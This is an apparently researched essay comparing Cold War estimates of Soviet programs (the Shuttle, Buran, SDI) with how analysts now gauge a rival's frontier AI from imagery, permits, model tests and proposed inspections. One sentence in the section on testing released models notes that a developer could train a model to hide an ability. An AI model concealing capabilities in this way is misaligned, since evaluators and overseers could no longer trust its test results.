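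Writers also disagree about how much influence Team B had. An introduction to a 2025 reprint of the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small. The agencies raised their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy soon afterward, but he attributes this to Soviet flight tests in late 1977 and early 1978. The new estimates implied that the Soviets could destroy most Minuteman silos by 1980 or 1981, a danger that Americans called the "window of vulnerability". By early 1984 the agencies had decided that the missiles were less accurate than they had thought, and they later moved the predicted date of the danger to the early 1990s. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the window never existed.

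## How Soviet analysts read the Space Shuttle and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Soviet analysts had far more published material about the United States than American analysts had about the Soviet Union. The United States published its budgets and congressional hearings, and any Soviet diplomat could subscribe to *Aviation Week*. Yet Soviet analysts took the Space Shuttle for a weapon, and in the 1980s Soviet leaders held up arms talks for years over an American missile defense that their own scientists doubted.

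### The Shuttle that made no economic sense

President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, a reusable spaceplane, in 1972. NASA said it would cut launch costs tenfold. TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet space research institute, checked the figures. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* quotes a 1995 interview with Yuri Mozzhorin, the institute's director at the time. He recalled that the Americans were putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit and planned to launch 1,770 tons on 60 Shuttle flights. They also planned to bring back 820 tons a year, though they were then bringing back nothing. The institute calculated that the Shuttle would save no money. Mozzhorin concluded that the program "clearly had a focused military goal". His researchers guessed that the Shuttle would carry experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into orbit and bring them home for adjustment.

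The institute was right to doubt NASA's plan. The Shuttle flew little more than 130 missions in thirty years, about as many as the plan had promised in just over two. But the researchers wrongly assumed that the American government had done the same calculation and believed the result, and they concluded that it must want the Shuttle for some other reason. In fact, as The Space Review puts it, the Americans were "lying to themselves". Governments often pay for large projects on the basis of optimistic forecasts, so bad economics is not strong evidence of a secret purpose.

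In a 1976 report described in The Space Review's *Target Moscow*, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze of the Institute of Applied Mathematics looked for anything the Shuttle could do better than an ordinary rocket. They found it worse at lifting cargo, because the orbiter itself made up about two-thirds of the mass that reached orbit, and worse at maneuvering in space, because it was so heavy. Its only advantage was in the atmosphere, where its wings let it land up to 2,040 kilometers to the side of its path. It could therefore take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, circle the Earth once and land at the same base, even though the Earth had turned beneath it. The US Air Force had asked for this ability, so Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze concluded that single-orbit military flights were the Shuttle's main purpose.

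Soviet analysts then worked out how the Shuttle might bomb Moscow. In their scenario, it would approach from the south, because most Soviet early-warning systems faced north. It would dip into the atmosphere and release a nuclear bomb at a height of 67 kilometers, and the bomb would hit the city three or four minutes later. The orbiter would then pull up, fire its engines and glide back to California.

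The report did not mention an obvious engineering problem with its scenario. The Shuttle's cargo doors were on top, and the crew could not open them during reentry. The report also mistranslated an American document that called the Pentagon an important future user of the Shuttle, so that the Pentagon became the main future user. The mathematicians knew about NASA's civilian plans but called them a "good cover". American analysts had made the same mistake in 1943, when they took German publications on atomic physics for a trick. More openness could not have corrected the Soviet report, because the mathematicians had already decided that a military Shuttle would look civilian.

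Some of the Soviet analysts' reasoning was mirror-imaging, meaning that they assumed the United States worked as their own country did. The Soviet Union had no civilian space agency, so a separation between NASA and the military may have seemed artificial to them. It had also tested a missile that could put a nuclear weapon into orbit and approach the United States from the south. Sikharulidze had helped plan the return of Soviet lunar spacecraft that skipped off the atmosphere, much as the bomber he imagined would.

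Soviet analysts had some basis for their suspicion of the Shuttle, since the Pentagon planned to use it and later launched secret satellites with it. In 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, warned that Shuttle launches northward over the Soviet Union could resemble an ICBM attack. But using the Shuttle to launch military satellites is very different from using it as an orbital bomber.

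### Buran

The Soviet government approved Buran, the Soviet shuttle, on 17 February 1976, nine days before the institute printed the mathematicians' report and more than a month before the institute's director, Mstislav Keldysh, signed it. The report therefore could not have persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to build Buran, as many accounts hold. Emil Popov, who attended many of the meetings that led to the decision, said that the report had played no part. It may have strengthened the leaders' commitment afterward, although Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who was in charge of Buran's airframe, called it "nonsense".

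The wider suspicion of the Shuttle did drive the decision to build Buran. The decree's first aim was to counteract the adversary's military use of space, and it required Buran to carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the Shuttle's capacity. Six Soviet institutions had concluded in June 1974 that such a vehicle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union, but the government ordered one anyway, largely because it could not work out what the American Shuttle was for.

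The Soviet Union copied the Shuttle to guard against uses that nobody had thought of yet, but the program took a large part of the Soviet space budget for a decade. Buran, the Soviet copy, flew once, without a crew, in November 1988. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the program soon ran out of money as the Defense Ministry realized how little purpose Buran served for its cost.

### What SDI was meant to do, and how to defeat it

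On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research program on missile defense. In the speech, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), he offered "a new hope for our children in the 21st century". The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

The American missile defense of 1969 would have stopped warheads near their targets. SDI's planners wanted several layers of defense, and the most ambitious would destroy missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines are burning. A missile in this phase is slow and easy to see, and destroying it destroys all its warheads at once. The program studied lasers and particle beams in orbit, and an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, but none of these weapons existed.

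The Soviet government asked a commission under Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist, to assess the technology behind the Strategic Defense Initiative. The commission concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, according to *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, Podvig's study of documents kept by a Soviet defense official. Soviet engineers had experience to draw on, having spent years on a laser to destroy warheads before giving up in 1978.

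Velikhov also helped organize a public group, and the physicist Roald Sagdeev and the defense analyst Andrei Kokoshin led its study of SDI. In January 1984 the Federation of American Scientists noted that the study's conclusions resembled those of American critics such as Richard Garwin. The Soviet group worked closely with American scientists, so this agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

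Soviet scientists argued that an attacker could defeat the system with decoys, missiles that spin, and engines that burn out sooner. A rough calculation shows why the last two would help. Suppose M missiles take off together, each has a boost phase of T seconds, a laser must heat each one for t seconds, and only a share f of the laser satellites are in range at any moment. The number of satellites the defender needs is

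n = M × t / (f × T)

The defender needs about 93 laser satellites to destroy 1,400 missiles if each missile takes 2 seconds, the boost phase lasts 300 seconds, and a tenth of the satellites are in range. If the missiles spin, the heat spreads around the whole body and each part of the skin receives only about a third as much (1/π), so the laser needs about 6 seconds per missile. If new engines also cut the boost phase to 100 seconds, the defender needs 840 satellites. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out misses and the time to re-aim, but it shows how changes to the missiles can multiply the cost of the defense.

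The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* argued at the time that such countermeasures were risky or expensive and would leave the Kremlin with little confidence in its missiles. Faster engines did require new missiles, which the Soviets could not have deployed before about the mid-1990s. But if the Velikhov commission was right about beam weapons, the new missiles would still have been ready in time to counter them.

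### Why Moscow was afraid anyway

The Soviets feared that even if SDI was too weak to stop a full Soviet attack, it might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. American intelligence applied the same logic to Soviet defenses in a National Intelligence Estimate for 1983. The New York Review of Books noted that Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, had called the prospect of a similar Soviet system "one of the most frightening" imaginable.

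Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative*, describes another fear, that the United States would use SDI's lasers to attack targets on the ground. Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group, though skeptical about the shield, devoted a chapter of its 1984 report to this danger.

The idea that SDI lasers could be used against cities had some technical basis. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could set fire to a city in minutes. A panel of American physicists told the State Department in March 1986 that such weapons were feasible, but that the United States would have no reason to use them because they were much less effective than nuclear weapons. This was a judgment about intention, and Gorbachev had already rejected that kind of assurance in a June 1985 letter to Reagan, writing that "any weapon system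 is evaluated by its capabilities". Military planners on both sides often followed that rule, so American statements about SDI's purpose carried almost no weight as evidence in Moscow.

### The design bureaus' answer

The Soviet organizations that built missiles and spacecraft wanted their own version of SDI, whatever the scientists thought of the American one. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programs. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, including the system around Moscow, and SK-1000 covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed it, without committing to deploy it.

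Podvig found that most of the projects were older than SDI. SK-1000 included the Mir space station and nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher then in development, probably because the industry hoped that an anti-SDI label would protect their funding. The American armed services had used estimates of Soviet forces in much the same way.

The best-known project was Skif, begun in 1976 to build a laser that would destroy satellites from orbit. The laser was far behind schedule, so in 1985 the government ordered a test spacecraft without it, called Skif-DM or Polyus. It was roughly 40 meters long and carried a radar and a low-power laser to practice tracking targets. The engineers also planned to test the future weapon's exhaust system. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, they meant to release xenon and krypton instead of carbon dioxide, so that American analysts would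 not recognize the exhaust of a gas laser.

By early 1987 Gorbachev was trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space, and officials canceled the tracking and exhaust experiments. He visited the launch site in May and, after some hesitation, authorized the flight, according to Astronautics Now. The rocket worked on 15 May, but a software error made the spacecraft turn too far after separation, so it fired its engines in the wrong direction and fell into the Pacific. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

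In late 1986 the Soviets were closer than the Americans to launching a large test spacecraft, but it had no weapon on board, and the laser that would have made it a weapon was not ready. Smithsonian magazine overstates this lead when it says the Soviets were closer to fielding a weapon in space.

### Reykjavik and the change of course

At their meeting in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, Gorbachev offered Reagan deep cuts in offensive weapons if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. When Gorbachev raised the danger that SDI could be used to attack targets on the ground, Reagan replied that this was not its purpose and that ballistic missiles did the job better. If the Soviet scientists were right that SDI would not work, the two leaders gave up cuts they both wanted because of a dispute over an unworkable system.

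Two days after the meeting, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, asked for faster work on countermeasures. In July 1987 the Defense Council, a smaller body that decided major security questions, received plans for missiles that were harder to intercept and for rockets that could attack SDI's satellites. Most of the plans used proven technology. The Soviets estimated that the program combining several of the anti-satellite projects would cost less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The leadership never carried out most of the plans for the missiles, but Podvig argues that having the plans gave it the confidence to negotiate without first stopping SDI.

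Early in 1987 Gorbachev separated SDI from the talks on intermediate-range missiles, and that December he signed a treaty eliminating those missiles. Some writers credit the separation to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile and publicly criticized the link in February 1987. Westwick doubts that one man could have changed the policy, and notes that the Soviets kept linking SDI to the talks on long-range weapons until 1989. Both accounts are consistent with a gradual retreat, in which Soviet leaders kept objecting to SDI long after they no longer treated it as urgent.

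### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union or force it to negotiate?

Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) and other books and articles argue that SDI forced Soviet leaders to make concessions by drawing their country into a technological race it could not afford. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, claims only that the program played some role in ending the Cold War.

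Podvig finds no sign in the documents that SDI added much to Soviet military spending. The most expensive items in the response, such as the Moscow defenses and Buran's launcher, were already under way, and most of the rest never got beyond plans. Wasteful military spending became a prominent subject in internal meetings only around 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. Podvig relies on what engineers built and tested because he considers Soviet cost figures very unreliable.

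The Soviets could have ruined themselves by trying to match SDI, but they did not build a nationwide defense. CIA (1987) estimated that one with 3,200 ground-based interceptors would cost about 50 billion rubles, more than the Soviets had spent on buying all strategic defenses in the previous ten years. In 1983, the CIA had already expected that they would not build one. Its analysts reported then that Moscow had many ways to respond to SDI, and they gave no indication that it would be unable to.

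The dates also weaken the claim that SDI forced the Soviets back to arms talks. They walked out in late 1983 and agreed to return in November 1984, but their internal assessments did not specifically cover SDI until about 1985. They returned with essentially the same positions on the main issues, while the Americans agreed to include space weapons in the talks. SDI then prevented an agreement at Reykjavik.

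This is strong evidence against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, but weaker evidence about what Gorbachev feared. The documents come mainly from the papers of one official, Vitalii Kataev, and a leader may worry about a future arms race without changing current spending. Gorbachev was worried about the military burden on the economy, and SDI may have added to that worry, but he had ample reason to want cuts without it.

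Sagdeev later wrote, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." The remark fairly describes Soviet diplomacy, which gave the United States a bargaining chip by treating a distant prospect as so important. It describes Soviet spending less well, since the government settled on cheap countermeasures and let the most exotic projects lapse. The Soviet Union overreacted more to the Shuttle than to SDI in financial terms, because of what it spent on Buran.

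### Was the 1984 test rigged?

In August 1993 *The New York Times* reported that SDI officials had faked a successful test in 1984 to deceive Moscow, and had also misled Congress. Its anonymous sources said the deception had helped persuade the Soviets to spend tens of billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* described the alleged method, in which a beacon on the target guided the interceptor, and reported that officials familiar with the tests firmly denied the allegation.

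The test was part of the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, in which an interceptor had to destroy a dummy warhead over the Pacific by colliding with it. Three attempts in 1983 failed, and the fourth succeeded in June 1984. The Army's SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office calls this the first successful intercept of its kind.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined the records and confirmed in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) that there was a plan to deceive the Soviets, but found that it applied only to the first two tests. According to Stars and Stripes (1994), explosives on the target would have blown it up after a near miss to make the miss look like a hit. The plan did not affect either result, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third test. In the fourth test, the interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor and hit it, although the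 Army had made the target easier for the sensor to see. GAO considered the enhancement reasonable, but noted that the Pentagon had not told Congress about it or the deception plan.

The auditors did not establish what Moscow believed. But a faked hit could not have misled Soviet analysts, because the only hit was real. That hit also revealed little about lasers in orbit, the part of SDI that worried Soviet leaders most. Many of the Soviet projects that the deception supposedly provoked had already begun in the 1970s.

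## What can be seen of a bomb, a missile and a frontier AI program

Soviet analysts who studied the Space Shuttle knew its size and budget but misjudged its purpose. An analyst studying a rival's AI program today can also see a lot of equipment without knowing what it is for.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer makes a model in a training run, which uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference and requires additional chips. AI compute is the processing capacity of all these chips.

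### The three programs stage by stage

In the table, "outside" means that satellites, sensors, intercepted signals or public records can reveal something. "Access only" means that only an inspector or an insider could see it. "Not visible" means that even an inspector at a known site would probably miss it. These marks are judgments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates the checks a country can make alone from those that need inspections or special features in the chips, and the AI column largely follows that division.

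| Stage | Atomic bomb | Missile | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Ore and calcium shipments: outside, in part. Plutonium stock: access only | Engines and guidance parts: access only | Power and cooling: outside. Number and type of chips: access only |
| Sites | Reactors and separation plants: outside | Test ranges, launch pads and silos: outside | Large data centers: outside. Who rents them: access only |
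| Tests | Explosions: outside | Flights: outside | Training runs and the developer's own tests: access only |
| Deployment | Stored bombs: not visible | Silos: outside. Warheads inside a missile: access only | Released models: outside. Models kept in the lab: access only. Copied weights: not visible |
| People | Leading physicists: outside, in part | Designers: access only | Researchers' employers: outside, in part. Their current work: access only |
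| Publications | Papers: outside, until secrecy began | Secret reports: access only | Papers: outside. Unpublished methods: access only |

The programs differ most at the testing stage. A bomb test can leave debris to sample, and a missile launch can be tracked. A training run takes place inside a building and produces a computer file, and its power use and heat look much like those of any other heavy computing.

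An AI program's inputs are also harder to trace than a bomb's. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. AI chips emit nothing distinctive, and companies sell them in very large numbers.

Frontier AI is easier to see in one respect, because its largest sites are very big. The largest by power capacity, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts.

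### Estimating a data center from imagery and permits

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes estimates for 96 large AI data centers. Its researchers usually hear of a site from news reports or company announcements and look for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. When they read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

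Free, low-resolution images are good enough to show when builders clear the ground and put on the roofs. To count the fans on each cooling unit, the researchers buy images in which a pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI's model estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates

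power for computers = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

The method can fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that was impossible for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

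Permits can be used to check estimates of a data center's power. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the generators' number and power. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. An analyst studying a secretive rival would have fewer such documents.

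The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies similar methods to two sites. The first is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day supported this. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images were a better guide to progress than the press release. Khazna also moved its expected date for the data center from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

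The second case is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. The local utility had said that one of its substations would supply 150 megawatts. The analyst saw another of about the same size and inferred that it would supply about as much, and the utility's announcement supported this. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although, according to the Federation, xAI's permits covered only 15. An image from that October showed 12. Estimates for the whole site, based on cooling equipment visible in imagery, were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts against a published figure of 300.

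Both sites were already well known. The Federation considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look generic. The SS-6 needed a railway, but an AI developer can build wherever it can get power, or spread its chips over several smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. In November 2025 it covered about 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

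### From cooling towers to compute at Horinger

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Writing for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate its compute in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. The table combines their figures with those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The figure of 224 megawatts follows from the other figures.

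| Step | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count the cooling units on four buildings | 286 megawatts | Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time, but equipment specifications allow a factor of 2 |
| Leave out the building that is not yet running | About 224 megawatts | Vapor and moving fans show that a building is working, but not how hard |
| Allow for empty racks, at 76 percent occupancy | 170 megawatts | The 76 percent is a reported average for the whole district |
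| Divide by the power each chip needs | 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips | The types come from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months from sale to use |
| Convert to H100-equivalents | 81,000 | Each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures |

An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power alone would change the result to about 58,000 or 113,000. Including the other errors, Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is almost four times the bottom.

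Even so, the estimate is good enough to compare Horinger with the world's largest site by compute, Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger has about 7 percent of its compute. If the Colossus 2 figure is right, the interval for Horinger runs from about 3 to 13 percent, so Horinger is far behind even at the top of the range.

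Comparing power alone would be misleading. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's megawatts, but its chips provide only about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,175 at Colossus 2. If Horinger held the same Nvidia chips as Colossus 2, its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above Cottier and Bye's interval, and its roof could look the same. Cottier and Bye have good reasons to think it holds Huawei's chips, since Huawei owns the site and the United States restricts exports of the best Nvidia ones, but those reasons come from trade and company records rather than the photographs.

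Forecasting is harder than counting, as it was with Soviet missile silos. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a quarter more than it now estimates.

### What imagery leaves out

An estimate of a site's compute indicates what the site could do. If the three running buildings at Horinger were used for a single training run for 90 days, at 40 percent of their peak rate, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly fifty times the figure that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful models of 2024. The 90 days and the 40 percent are invented for this example. The same buildings could instead spend those 90 days running models that answer customers' questions, and a satellite photograph would look almost the same.

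Information about how such sites are used usually comes from people and documents. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training, according to TechNode (2026). That information came from people familiar with the plan, and no image of the finished building could confirm it.

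Photographs also can't show who rents the chips. SpaceXAI owns the first Colossus, but in May 2026 the American developer Anthropic agreed to use all of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. An analyst who credited that compute to the site's owner would have overrated SpaceXAI and underrated Anthropic. At a 221-megawatt site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI can say only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's (*VNET Bayin Ulanqab*).

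Renting across borders creates a larger problem, because an analyst who counted only buildings in China would miss all the foreign compute that China uses remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, puts that compute at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, or about twelve times Horinger's capacity, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

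Counting every chip in a country would instead overstate the size of its frontier AI program, since most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI points out. For China, even the total is uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data-center capacity, which includes ordinary computing, differ by a factor of 15.

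Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. If a laboratory halved that requirement, Horinger could do the work of a site twice its size without adding a cooling tower. Some recent models also improve when they use more compute on each answer. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. Compute is therefore useful for judging how much a developer can attempt, but less useful for judging how good its models are.

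A developer may also use its best model only inside the laboratory, for example to write software or help with research. Outsiders would then see no product or announcement and would have to rely on insiders or leaks.

Copied weights are even harder to detect. A spy who stole a frontier model's weights would give his government the finished model, with no training run for anyone to notice. Soviet atomic spies stole a bomb design, but their government still had to make the plutonium, which left traces such as the Bitterfeld calcium. A government with stolen weights would need only enough chips to run the model, and it might already have them for ordinary purposes.

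Other evidence could fill some of these gaps. Wasil and colleagues suggest heat sensors, electricity records, customs data, large payments and whistleblowers. They also list ways to evade each one, such as putting a data center inside a power plant, releasing its heat into a large body of water, buying through shell companies or using older chips. Using several of these methods at once would add expense and delay, so they would probably hide a modest program better than a very large one.

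### Testing a released model

Analysts of frontier AI can test some of the systems they study, whereas their American predecessors in the Cold War could not test-fire a Soviet SS-9 missile. Anyone can question a public chatbot, and some developers also publish their models' weights. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking Chinese releases of this kind. An analyst can run such a model on his own computers, repeat a test as often as he likes, and retrain the model to see what else it can do.

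Test results can be much more precise than an estimate of compute. If a model answers 80 percent of 500 test questions correctly, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. The analysts who argued about the SS-9 had seven flights to study and had not chosen what those flights tested.

A high score on a well-chosen test shows what a model can do, but a low score may only mean that the tester prompted it badly or lacked the right tools. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability. The developer also chooses what to release and when, as the Soviet authorities chose what to fly over Moscow on May Day. If a laboratory holds each model back for six months before releasing it, foreign testers are measuring where the laboratory stood at least six months ago. A released model therefore shows the minimum its developer can do, and estimates of compute help analysts judge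 how far above that minimum the developer might be.

### Why an agreement might need inspectors

Intelligence agencies can tolerate wide uncertainty, but a government that has promised to limit its own AI will want to know whether its rival is doing the same. Suppose two countries agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. Satellites could find a large data center, but could not show whether a run inside it exceeded that size. Someone would have to examine the records, or the chips would have to report their own use.

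Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments often refuse that kind of access. In their model, one state can secretly arm and another tries to catch it. In each period, secret arming costs k and has a chance λ of producing the new weapon, which would be worth G to the cheater. The agreement is worth S more to the two sides together than having none. If the weapon is not yet ready, the other side detects the cheating with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that people apply to future gains, the agreement can hold without inspections if

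(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the cheater's expected loss from exposure, whether the monitor detects the work or the finished weapon reveals it. The right side is the cheater's expected gain. Take the invented values G = 10, S = 4 and k = 0.5. If cheating has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, the monitor must detect it about 22 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, the monitor must detect it about 79 percent of the time. Monitoring that is good enough for a slow program can therefore be far too weak for a fast one, which matters for AI because a training run may take only months.

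Inspections make cheating more likely to be detected, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes unsafe. If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both would be better off with one.

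Coe and Vaynman find a conflict between inspection and secrecy throughout the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would catch more Soviet concealment but also expose more American secrets. The 1972 strategic arms agreement avoided this problem because satellites could count fixed missile silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because their launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s, American officials proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

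Iraq is their clearest case of failure. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had disarmed would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

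Other scholars blame domestic politics for most arms control failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are strong because the tradeoff is usually severe. But in their own account of the 1987 treaty, politics mattered more than this suggests. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they concluded that their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence rather than military strength. The gate sensor does support Coe and Vaynman's main point, because it reduced how much the Soviets had to reveal.

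Daley applies the argument to AI. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers could also reveal how fast the country could redirect its compute in a crisis, which sites do secret government work, and how a leading company trains its models. They might also show a saboteur where to strike. This problem is worse for an AI data center than for a missile silo, because the same chips may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies in a single week.

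Daley also expects better analysis to make the problem harder. A government that hands over dull records today has to consider what its rival's future AI might infer from them. It may therefore offer less, which leaves more doubt and leads doubters on the other side to demand more access. He proposes that monitoring equipment should reveal only whether the inspected side is complying, and that the inspected side should be able to verify what the equipment released. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

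Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear record. He finds that the strongest system for verifying each of the main kinds of agreement (weapons limits, test bans and non-proliferation) has had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Governments also revealed more than one might expect. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

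He concludes that checks on large training runs could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if engineers and governments prepare. Engineers would need secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would need to start with a limited system that they could expand quickly, much as inspections of intermediate-range missiles came before inspections of long-range ones.

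This is a fair reading of the nuclear systems, but the record is short, and a violation that nobody detected would not appear in it. Baker also limits his argument to training on thousands of specialized chips, so it does not cover copied weights or gains from better algorithms. The failures he reports mostly involved sites inspectors did not know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on the sites governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including Iraq's before 1991.

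An AI agreement would face the same difficulty with chips. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026. The buildings now running at Horinger hold about 113,000 of them, and inspectors would have to account for the rest.

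## Which Cold War errors would recur in judging a rival's AI

Until an agreement lets inspectors into data centers, the United States has to judge Chinese AI from outside, much as it once judged Soviet missiles. It was surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as recent American ones such as OpenAI's o1. Goldstein and Salib describe something of a panic in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), and President Trump called the model a "wake-up call". In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold quotes a report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. This suggests that the intelligence agencies gave no clear warning, although officials who had ignored one might also claim to be surprised.

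### How far behind is China?

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. He said it was "still unclear" when artificial general intelligence might arrive, meaning AI that performs at least as well as humans in every cognitive field.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judges that it aims to become the global leader by 2030. The assessment gives AI far more attention than those of the previous two years did, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But its AI section doesn't estimate how far behind China is or how much compute it has. In the same document, the agencies forecast that the number of missiles able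 to strike the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They may have similar figures for AI in secret estimates.

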